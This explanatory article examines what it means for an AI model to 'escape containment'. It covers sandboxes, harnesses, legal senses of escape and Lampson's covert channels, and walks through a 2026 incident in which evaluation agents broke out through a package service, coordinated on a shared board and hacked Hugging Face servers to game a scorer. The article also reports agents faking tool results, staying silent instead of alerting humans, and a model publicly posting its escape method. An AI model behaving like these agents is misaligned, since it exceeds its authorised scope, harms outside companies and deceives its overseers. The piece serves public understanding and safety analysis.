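# What it means for an AI model to escape containment

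## What an AI model consists of and what is meant to contain it

In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported that AI models had escaped. ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026), and The Washington Post ran *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described a model that "escaped containment". The main event behind these reports was a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, during which the software under test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A reader cannot tell from the headlines what got out, or what it got out of. The answer depends on what a model consists of, where it runs and which barriers its developer puts around it.

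### Weights and instances

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. Its developer produces them through training, in which a program repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a text and adjusts the numbers to improve its guesses. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware, with software to do the arithmetic. The model can then take a text and generate a continuation of it.

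Whoever holds the weights can do with them what people do with any file. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that anyone may download. After the July break-in OpenAI went the other way with the model it held chiefly responsible: according to Quartz (2026), the company said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. Those are things one does to a file. (They show that OpenAI still had its copy. They would not, by themselves, rule out a second copy somewhere else.)

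An instance is one running use of the weights. When thousands of people use a chatbot at the same moment, thousands of instances are running, but one loaded copy of the weights can serve many of them at once. Each instance works from its own text and has no access to the others' text unless something connects them. When a user closes a conversation, that instance ends and the weights stay the same.

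People ordinarily use "the model" to mean both the file and the instance, and often the commercial product too, which causes much of the confusion about what "escape" means.

### Tools, agents and evaluations

The weights produce only text. To make a model useful for work on a computer, a programmer gives it tools, which are operations that another program carries out at the model's request, such as searching the web, opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Engineers call a model with tools an agent, but they don't mean that it has intentions of its own, as the word implies in everyday English. If someone asks which invoices are overdue, a plain chatbot gives advice on how to find out, whereas an agent with access to the accounts folder can open the files and draw up the list.

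Developers run evaluations before and after releasing a model to test what it can do or tends to do. Some are like school exams, with right and wrong answers. Others give an agent a job and check the result. The evaluation at issue in July was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models were capable of. Companies run many such tests. That same month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to the company's report as cited in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026).

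### Sandboxes and the network access they allow

An agent that can run commands may run harmful ones. It may delete the wrong folder by mistake or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page, and a hacking test requires it to run harmful commands. Developers therefore run the commands in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts which code can run and whether its effects can reach anything outside. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model calls for, such as editing a PowerPoint. If the agent damages the files or the virtual computer itself, the developer discards that computer and starts another. OpenAI also meant to keep agents isolated from one another in most of its training and testing.

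A sandbox with no connections at all would be safer but much less useful. Programming tasks constantly require software packages, ready-made code that programmers download as needed, and an agent that cannot install them fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. So developers open a narrow route out. At OpenAI, this route led to Artifactory, an outside vendor's package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but Artifactory did, so that it could fetch packages. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the sandbox was never completely cut off.

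"No internet access" can thus be true of the sandbox but false of a neighboring service. It can also be false of both. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions included a statement that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm had left the machines connected. Such a statement may influence what the model produces, but the network settings are what block or allow connections. Miner advises schools that buy AI tools to treat the statement as a description and to check those settings.

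The strict alternative is an air gap, with no connection between the test machines and anything else. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI probably should have found a way to build one, though he added that he did not know the details of its setup. Ji said that with an air gap, a company might have to fly engineers who are used to working through the cloud to a data centre to plug into the network on site.

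### The path of a single command

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet of sales and asks for the March total. Besides the weights and the sandbox, a third component is at work, a program that calls the model and handles its requests. Engineers call it the harness. A typical round goes like this:

1. The harness sends a text to the servers that hold the weights. The text contains the user's request and a description of each available tool.
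2. An instance of the model continues the text. Instead of an answer it produces a structured request, which names a tool and gives a command, here one that adds up a column of the spreadsheet.
3. The harness recognises the request and passes the command to the sandbox, usually on another machine.
4. The sandbox runs the command as any computer would, and the command prints a number or an error message.
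5. The harness adds the printed result to the text so far and sends it all back to the servers, where the instance produces either a further request or the final answer.

A long task repeats the round hundreds or thousands of times. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for programmers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The model only writes the text of the request, whether the tool's code runs in the customer's own application, like the tool for typing commands, or on Anthropic's servers, like web search.

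The model only writes requests and the harness carries them out, but this separation offers little reassurance if the harness runs every request without checking it. Writing a command is then nearly the same as running it. Still, the harness gives people a place to intervene, because it can refuse a request, hold it until a person approves, or simply record it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an arrangement in which a log of every model call, tool call and result lets engineers reconstruct a whole run afterwards.

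### The model is usually not in the sandbox

In the five steps above, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the instance runs there too. The sandbox holds the spreadsheet, the command while it runs, and any files the command creates. So when journalists write that a model is "in" a sandbox, they normally mean that the model's commands run there.

Anthropic has made the separation a selling point. *Scaling Managed Agents*, subtitled "Decoupling the brain from the hands", describes a design in which the model can begin work on a task before any sandbox exists. In the design that Anthropic wanted to replace, the harness (the program that called Claude) and the running code shared one container, a common kind of sandbox, close to the customer's passwords. If the container crashed, the run was lost. Even in that design, Claude's weights were outside the container.

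A hobbyist who downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer may have the weights and the harness on the same machine that executes the agent's commands. An agent there could in principle read the file containing its weights. For the large commercial models in the 2026 reports, separation is normal, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of its sandboxes as places that execute actions.

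The sandbox still limits the agent's reach, meaning the systems and data the agent can read or change. Reach is what matters to a company whose servers an agent might break into. An agent can exceed its permitted reach while its weights stay where they are stored.

### Four barriers

Since the parts sit in different places, "containment" covers several barriers, and each can fail while the others hold.

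1. Around the sandbox. This one limits the files and machines that an agent's commands can touch. It includes the rules on network access and the separation between one agent's workspace and another's.
2. Around the developer's internal network. A command that gets past the sandbox may still land on company machines without a free path to the internet, and access rights decide what it can do there. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, describes the July events in this order: out of the sandbox, across OpenAI's internal systems, and only then online.
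3. Around the weights. Encryption, access rights and limits on outgoing data protect the file, against thieves and careless employees as much as against any agent. When OpenAI listed its repairs in August, it named more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet access and further control over access to weights as separate items.
4. Around the output. Text that leaves by the permitted route can still do something outside if a person, or another program, acts on it. A programmer who pastes a model's code into a live system has carried it past every technical barrier, so the protection here is review before use.

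The fourth barrier can fail through software as well as through human gullibility. Miner recounts findings that the security firm Pillar Security published in July about several coding assistants. In one assistant, Cursor, the agent wrote a command into a settings file in the folder where it had permission to work. Although the sandbox itself held, a part of Cursor outside it read the file and ran the command when the agent's turn ended.

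The barriers also do not form concentric rings around the weights. An agent may get from its sandbox to the internet without getting near the weights, while an agent that spreads through its developer's internal network may get much closer to them without ever going online.

### Why going online looks like moving out

Self-exfiltration is a model's copying of its own weights, without permission, to computers its developer does not control. Many readers of the 2026 headlines seem to have pictured this, but the escape in those headlines was a different event. Self-exfiltration requires access to the weights file, a way to send out a very large amount of data, and hardware at the other end that can run the model. Internet access helps with sending the data but does little for the other two requirements.

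Verbs of motion invite the mix-up because they suggest that the model itself travels. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes a November speech in which Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, spoke of agents that "escaped, broke into Hugging Face, but came back". This is fair shorthand for where the agents' commands took effect, but taken literally it means that the agents themselves left and returned. Fortune (2026), retelling a talk by OpenAI executives, wrote that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which sounds like reproduction. OpenAI's August account describes agents working in separate runs and, for some tasks, a feature that lets a model delegate work to other agents. Those would be further instances of weights that OpenAI was already running. Fiction and decades of speculation about machines that copy themselves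 to safety probably add to the confusion.

Coverage of a smaller event shows how much depends on word choice. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got through a gap in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) has a second title in the page's code, in which the agent "escaped its sandbox". TechSpot's headline was *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and The Straits Times' was *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Readers of TechSpot's headline may well imagine a fugitive rather than the web connection described in Stan's main title.

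One practical way to distinguish the two cases is by what happens when the developer switches the instance off. In September the automatic stop failed, and a person halted the run by hand more than two hours later. OpenAI could do this because the run was on its own machines, and afterward no instance was left to send queries. A model that had copied its weights to outside hardware and started up there would have kept running. Switching off an instance cannot undo effects that have already spread. In one of the incidents that Anthropic found, Claude had published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The package was an ordinary program that did not need a model to keep working.

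## What "escape" means for gases, prisoners and programs

In English, "it escaped" could describe the agent that queried another company's chatbot, the software package that kept running without a model, or a model that had copied its own file to a stranger's computer. People used the verb this loosely long before they applied it to AI.

### Two uses of one verb

The American Heritage Dictionary first defines the verb *escape* as breaking loose from confinement, such as a jail, and next as leaking or seeping out of an enclosure, as gas does from a vent. The noun has the same two senses. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of escape* includes examples of both. Prisoners attempt "a daring escape", a description that wouldn't fit a gas, and there is "an accidental escape of poisonous gases".

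Gas escapes from a pipe when the pipe has a hole and the pressure inside is higher than outside, and the word doesn't imply that the gas wanted to get out. A prisoner who escapes has normally wanted to get out, looked for a way and taken it. Listeners tell these meanings apart by the subject of the verb, which is easy with "gas" or "prisoner". They have no settled habit for "AI model", so they may assume that, like a prisoner, it wanted to leave, had a plan and had somewhere to go, though the writer may not have meant any of this.

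Animals and plants fall between gases and prisoners. A fox that digs under a fence is getting itself out. A farmer would also say a cow had escaped if it followed the grass through a gap in the hedge, though the cow probably didn't intend to leave. Biologists use "escape" as a noun for a garden plant that has spread, and Wordnik defines this sense as a cultivated plant or confined animal that has become established in the wild. The original plant may still be in the flower bed if only its seed got out.

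"Escape" seems to have been used first about people. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Escape* (1913) traces the verb to the Late Latin for "out of one's cape", as when someone gets away by slipping out of a cloak. That may be why people think of a prisoner first. But the word is also literal when used of a gas, just as "leg" is literal when used of a table.

### Escape in English law

English judges have had to define "escape" more strictly than dictionaries do, because money depended on it. In the early 1860s two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, had a reservoir built over hidden, disused mine shafts. Apparently nobody knew where the shafts led. As the reservoir filled, the water broke through them and ran along old underground workings into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine.

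In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable even though it was their engineer and contractor who had been careless. The Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, from the court below, that whoever brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must confine it at his own risk and answer for the natural consequences if it gets out. Lord Cranworth added that it made no difference how careful the owner had been. Blackburn thought the rule covered "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches", and his examples included fumes from an alkali works.

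The same rule therefore covered the escape of a cow and the escape of a smell. The judges asked who had brought the thing to the place it escaped from and whose land it had reached, regardless of what the cow intended.

In *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946, usually cited as 1947, the year of the volume that contains it), the difficulty was how far something must travel to count as an escape. The Ministry of Supply had sent Mrs Read to inspect shell production at a factory that Lyons ran. In August 1942 a shell exploded there, killing one man and injuring her and several others. She argued that a company making high explosives should be liable for the harm they do, however careful it is, and did not claim that anyone had been negligent.

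The Lords rejected this. Lawyers still cite *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* for Viscount Simon's definition of escape as movement from a place that the defendant occupies or controls to a place "outside his occupation or control". Mrs Read was inside the factory when the shell exploded. Whatever hit her had not left the company's land, so nothing had escaped and the rule did not apply.

The exploding shell got out of its casing but did not escape in this sense, because the rule governed what neighbouring occupiers of land owe each other, and the relevant boundary was the one between their properties. On the same reasoning, a splinter that flew over the fence and cracked a neighbour's window would have escaped, though it would have done far less harm. Whether something has escaped depends on where it went, regardless of how much damage it did.

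Two judges of the House of Lords in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003) used the word in different ways about the same water. A council's pipe, which supplied a block of 66 flats, had cracked unnoticed. The water soaked through an old landfill site and brought down part of a railway embankment, leaving 27 metres of Transco's gas main without support. The repair cost £93,681. Lord Bingham wrote, without any fuss, that water had "escaped" from the pipe. Lord Scott held that there had been no escape, because the pipe, the landfill site and the embankment all belonged to the council. I.e. the water had escaped from the pipe but had done its damage without escaping from the land. (Lord Bingham also decided against Transco, but on the ground that an ordinary water supply is neither exceptionally dangerous nor an unusual use of land.)

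People can disagree just as much about what escaped. In *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), a fire started in the wiring of a tyre fitter's workshop in Hereford, spread to about 3,000 tyres and destroyed Mr Gore's premises behind the workshop. The trial judge found for Mr Gore, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) summarises the reasoning: the tyre fitter had brought the tyres onto his land, but only the fire escaped, and he had not brought that. A reader who learns that "the model escaped" can make the trial judge's mistake, because what got out of a company's control may not be what the company keeps on its servers.

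Judges have also had to ask who or what caused an escape. In *Transco*, Lord Hoffmann listed cases in which they excused the owner of the water because a vandal had blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, an exceptional rainstorm had fallen, or a rat had gnawed through a gutter box. The water escaped in every case, and the cause affected only who had to pay. Lord Hoffmann thought little of what such exceptions had left of the rule, and remarked that counsel could not find anyone who had won a reported case under it since the Second World War. The cases are therefore a poor guide to getting compensation, but they show people arguing very carefully about the verb "escape".

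### Programs, data and attackers

Computer scientists took up the word early. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, as when a firm puts its accounts through a tax program it did not write. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from opening files that the firm had not made available to it. But the program has to read some of the accounts, and it may pass what it reads to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a program that calculates badly at least leaves wrong results as evidence, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it. Unlike gas leaking from a tank, leaked data is a copy, and the original stays where it was.

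Lampson listed the routes he could think of, from the obvious to the very odd:

- The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read later, or simply sends the owner a message.
- It encodes the data in the bill. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, but a strict format for bills can cut the leak to a few bits (ones and zeros) or a few tens of them.
- It opens and closes a file on a system that won't let two programs use the same file at once. A second program keeps testing whether the file is free, and reads each answer as a one or a zero.
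- It alternates between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk. A program elsewhere on the same computer watches the machine's performance change and decodes the pattern.

He called the last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody built it to carry information. Such a channel would be noisy and perhaps extremely slow, but with a suitable code the message would get through.

One remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this would work but called it "quite impractical". His alternative was to let it call only programs that are confined or trusted, and to have the customer, rather than the confined program, determine what goes into the bill and every other remaining channel. This may mean deliberately slowing the program down. If the slowdown is too great, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. OpenAI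 faced the same trade-off half a century later with the package service for its sandboxes.

Lampson used "escape" in both senses. He wrote of paths by which data can "escape from confinement", and then of a misbehaving program that may be "trapped as a result of an attempt to escape". Presumably no reader in 1973 took this to mean that the program wanted to be free. The "attempt" was an instruction that a programmer had written. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program when it runs, not part of the program itself. The same must be true of escape. The same program, reading a certain folder, may be escaping on one computer and doing its job on another.

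Security engineers later used the word in two standard terms. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical computer, the host, can run many of them for unrelated customers. In a *virtual machine escape*, someone inside a virtual machine exploits a flaw in the software that runs it and gains the ability to run commands on the host. In 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike publicised VENOM, a well-known flaw of this kind in code that imitated a floppy-disk drive. A *sandbox escape* is a similar breakout from any restricted environment, or sandbox. Web browsers, for example, run the code of web pages in a sandbox, so a malicious page cannot read the visitor's files unless its code escapes.

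Engineers used both terms for years before anyone connected a language model to a command line. They would say that the code or the attacker had escaped, although the attacker was in another building. They meant that the attacker could now read and change things on the host as well as inside the virtual machine, so the same event was also a break-in to the host.

### A working definition

Something escapes when it crosses a boundary without the permission of whoever maintains that boundary to keep it in. This definition can cover the gas, the cow, the reservoir and the floppy-disk drive.

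This definition excludes rain that runs downhill from one field to the next, because nobody was keeping it in. The Lords in *Rylands* drew much the same distinction when they contrasted the reservoir with water that drains naturally from a higher mine into a lower one. The definition also excludes a dog whose owner opens the gate, because the dog has permission to leave. It doesn't require whatever escapes to be alive or to want to leave, so an AI model can escape without intending to. Someone could object that this is decided by fiat, but it follows the wider of the two ordinary uses of "escape", the one that includes gas. A reader who thinks that only a being with intentions can escape can add that as a further condition, but will still need to know what happened in order to apply it.

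Finding that out takes three questions.

1. What got out? (The tyres or the fire?)
2. Past which boundary? (The pipe or the edge of the council's land?)
3. By whose doing? (The rat's, the vandal's, or that of the programmer who wrote the leak into the tax program?)

These make it easier to define several related words. A release is a passage that the keeper permits, so a company that publishes its model's weights has released them, even if it later regrets doing so. In a theft, an outsider takes the thing away. "Leak" is ambiguous, since a gas leak is a slow escape and Lampson's programs leaked data on purpose. For an AI model's files, it is clearer to use "leak" only when people disclose them, deliberately or by mistake, and the model does nothing. Something spreads when it extends over an area, with or without a boundary. Mr Stannard's fire spread through his own workshop before it escaped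 to Mr Gore's premises, and weeds can spread over open ground without escaping from anywhere. Something can also escape without spreading, as when a virus leaves a laboratory on somebody's sleeve but never infects anyone.

### An unlocked cage, a thief and a late prisoner

If a parrot's owner forgets to latch the cage and the parrot pushes the door open and flies off, it has escaped by the definition, because the cage was there to keep it in and the owner had not let it go. The unfastened latch is a reason to blame the owner. In *Regina v Timmis*, a 1976 Court of Appeal case, police stopped a driver, who failed a breath test, and left him alone in a police car for a considerable time. He got out, crossed the road and spent about an hour in a pub. He later gave himself up, and nobody suggested he had been hiding. The prosecution still charged him with escape, and a motion to dismiss the indictment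 failed.

It is harder to say whether an agent has escaped when the boundary was missing. In some of Anthropic's test runs, the machines were online by mistake. It seems better to count the limit that people meant to enforce and thought they were enforcing. On a strict reading of "maintains", Claude passed no boundary in those runs, since nobody was maintaining one. That reading has the odd result that a prisoner can escape through a badly built wall but not through a gap where the keeper forgot to build one. If the intended limit counts, the mistake that left the machines online belongs in the answer to "by whose doing?", along with whatever the agent did once it was connected.

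The stolen animal is more of a problem for the definition. A thief who lifts a dog over a garden fence takes it past a boundary meant to keep it in, without the owner's permission. This meets the definition, but anyone would call it theft. Requiring that the thing not be carried would solve the problem for dogs but not for data, including a model's weights, which move only when something copies them. Whether a file escaped or was stolen therefore depends on who copied it. The definition alone identifies only an unauthorised passage, so the choice between "escaped" and "stolen" should wait until the third question is answered.

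What the thief does also affects whether the dog has escaped, and from whom. If he only cuts the fence and the dog runs off, it has escaped with help, much as the water did when the vandal left the tap running. If he drives away with the dog and it jumps out of his car, it has escaped from the thief.

A prisoner may go home on weekend leave and fail to return on time. He left the prison with permission and may still be somewhere he was allowed to be the day before, so he has only missed a deadline. Lawmakers have disagreed about whether that is enough to count as escape. In England, Parliament made overstaying temporary release a separate offence in 1995. In the United States, Congress provided that a federal prisoner's wilful failure to return on time shall be "deemed" an escape, a word legislators tend to use when they suspect the ordinary meaning doesn't cover the case. Under the definition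 above, he has escaped only if the permission's time limit counts as part of the boundary. For software it often should, because permissions on a computer commonly expire. An agent may receive a password for one job and still be using it after the job is over, on a system it had permission to enter.

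## When an agent reaches systems outside its sandbox

When an agent escapes its sandbox, its commands take effect on machines that the developer meant to close off, or retrieve data from them. The weights stay on the developer's servers and the instance keeps running there, much as a person can break into another company's server while sitting at home.

### Escape as a gain in reach

An agent escapes its sandbox when it becomes able to read or change something that the developer meant the sandbox to keep out of its reach. A failed attempt is not an escape, even if the logs look alarming.

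This sense of "escape" is broader than the older engineering one, in which an intruder's code ends up running on the host computer. An agent can reach outside systems while all its code stays in the sandbox, if another machine fetches things for it.

The definition also leaves open how far the agent got. An agent has escaped whether it can open a single public web page that its developer had blocked or holds administrator rights over another firm's servers. So readers learn very little from "the agent escaped" unless they also know which systems it reached and whether it could change them or only read them.

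### Notes on a package service

The break-in at Hugging Face began, in a sense, with a spreadsheet task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run received the task on 8 May, with links to files on Google Drive that its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get the files through Artifactory, the package service, which had an internet connection. The agent failed, but left a file on the service.

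Four days later another agent needed a file from a protein database and left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing packages, which also let them write files that others could read, so they didn't have to break into anything.

This was already a modest escape by the definition above. OpenAI intended to keep these agents isolated from one another, but one could now read what another had written.

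By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 26 June, agents used another flaw to obtain administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to an evaluation on ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

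On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI's security staff then discovered the administrator-level break-in, closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the notes. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the notes meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Training had probably encouraged some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that it may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test setup to access the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded the result.

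### From Artifactory to Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a second account of the days that followed. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and a copy of the messages.

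OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On 8 July some of them again found a way to make the rebuilt Artifactory fetch outside pages. They also found a new way to leave notes, by putting text in folder names. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the main board, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

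The agents' reach then grew quickly:

- On 9 July agents got out of their containers into the virtual machines around them. They also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open on the web, and used it as a more convenient base for going online.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.
- On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built in such a way that Hugging Face's own servers, in processing it, handed over confidential files. By the afternoon agents could run commands on those servers.
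- By the next morning they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages as one. This had taken less than 13 hours from the first command.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack started, and found that over 90% of them joined in. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

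To keep control of the servers, one agent installed an ordinary script with no model in it. Every few seconds the script checked a file for new commands, ran them and posted the results where agents could read them. This is perhaps the clearest illustration of how little has to move between systems for an agent to keep control of outside servers. The script ran on Hugging Face's machines while the model instances ran at OpenAI, and only short texts and data passed between them.

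Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

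Meanwhile, agents had gone back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. A day later, they found that credentials recovered from the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

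An escape can involve more than one agent, as one event of 19 July shows. In a separate run, agents built on a different model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to create a new administrator login. The earlier agents didn't need to be running any more, because the access they had gained was stored in a file that any agent able to read it could use.

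### What the agents were looking for

The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit one specified flaw in one target program, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and for many of these, exploiting the specified flaw probably cannot yield the answer. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

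OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had looked for secret information to cheat with, and in its August report that they were looking for solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

According to METR, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag in the intended way. In their messages, they treated this check as the real obstacle. They looked for a way to fool it and searched Hugging Face for the scorer's code or records of earlier runs. But OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag, so the attack gained them nothing,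 as OpenAI points out.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or earlier runs in 89. It classified the scorer as the main reason in about 60% of transcripts, and solutions or earlier runs in about 30%. METR did not check these classifications closely, and notes that the two reasons are hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's successful run would serve either purpose, so OpenAI and METR may disagree less than their summaries suggest.

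The transcripts also contain the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working out the next step. Many agents wrote there that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it." A third had stopped for the same reason, but when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and carried on.

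A few agents declined to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical." Others objected only to particular tactics. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). No email was sent, although both agents were working from a machine that agents had hacked. METR's search found between three and six agents that wrote about whether to alert a human, but none of them did.

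These findings have several caveats. METR's staff could not read 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words long, in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes that METR found were small experiments, but more convincing fakes would have been harder to find. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The figures for the message board are more reliable, because METR had a copy of the board and could trace nearly all of a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

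### Whether any weights left OpenAI

Neither account reports that weights left the company. OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed chronology, from the first stray file in April to the clean-up in July, and lists no weights among the things that went out. It does report that agents sent a signing key to an outside site, stored programs and credentials in a stranger's account with an outside storage service, and moved Hugging Face's private data around the web.

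However, OpenAI never explicitly says that no weights were copied. METR's silence on this is weak evidence, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the extent of the security breach out of the investigation. METR also examined only the period up to 13 July, six days before agents got deepest into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the 956 secrets included keys to Artifactory and to a monitoring tool, but doesn't say whether any of them would have given access to where it stores its weights.

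By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It later moved them to restricted storage, deleted the old copies and began changing the keys. A company might take these steps after a theft, or simply as a precaution after intruders got into its systems.

A little indirect evidence also suggests that no weights left OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face slowed when the coordinating agents' runs ended at OpenAI, and METR found no sign of those agents working from anywhere else. Nothing in the messages METR describes suggests that the agents were looking for weights, and their projects were about the scorer, the target programs and the records of their own runs. Most likely no weights left, but only OpenAI was in a position to check, and it has not put that conclusion in writing.

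### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported a smaller case in April 2026, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks). Researchers had given an early version of the model a sandbox from which it could contact only a few chosen services. A simulated user then told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge of the test.

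The model gained general internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. According to the system card, it did not show an ability to access its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

Press accounts contradict each other on whether anyone told the model to get out, but according to the system card, testers did. The sandbox failed to enforce its limits, so engineers can fairly call the event a sandbox escape, even though the model got out at the testers' request. That request covered a message to one researcher, so the model went beyond it when it posted on public websites.

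In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the agents were told to attack a single target. They also reached other systems, including Artifactory's administrator account and Hugging Face's servers, which no one had asked them to do. Saying that both models "escaped" hides this difference in their instructions.

### The objection that the sandbox was badly built

Some people in the security business think the word "escape" gives the agents too much credit. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of Coder argues that many sandboxes are so poorly built that agents can easily get out, and that the events of July would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells software for running the workspaces of programmers and AI agents, so it stands to gain if customers compare sandboxes.

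He uses a public scoring scheme that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit, and 4 if the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network connection to misuse. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 because the permitted way out ran through one piece of software, and a flaw in that software was enough to open the boundary. He could not find enough public information to give most of the other layers a firm score.

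In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the founders of two security firms describe similar incidents. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai recalls that in 2019 his company's prototype, running on a co-founder's home network, logged into a device with a default password it had found online and got out through a misconfigured firewall. Antani accuses the big AI companies of "fear-mongering". Evan Peña of Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a hacking exercise because the answer might be on the system behind it. Both firms build agents for defenders, so they may benefit from saying they met the problem first. Their stories are evidence that such breakouts are not new, but little evidence that "breakout", the word Axios uses throughout, is wrong.

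However, OpenAI said that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Installing updates doesn't protect a company from a flaw that its supplier hasn't discovered. To get past the sandbox in July, the agents had to find the flaws and work out how to use them. Hugging Face's production servers also had previously unknown flaws, although the company had good reason to protect them.

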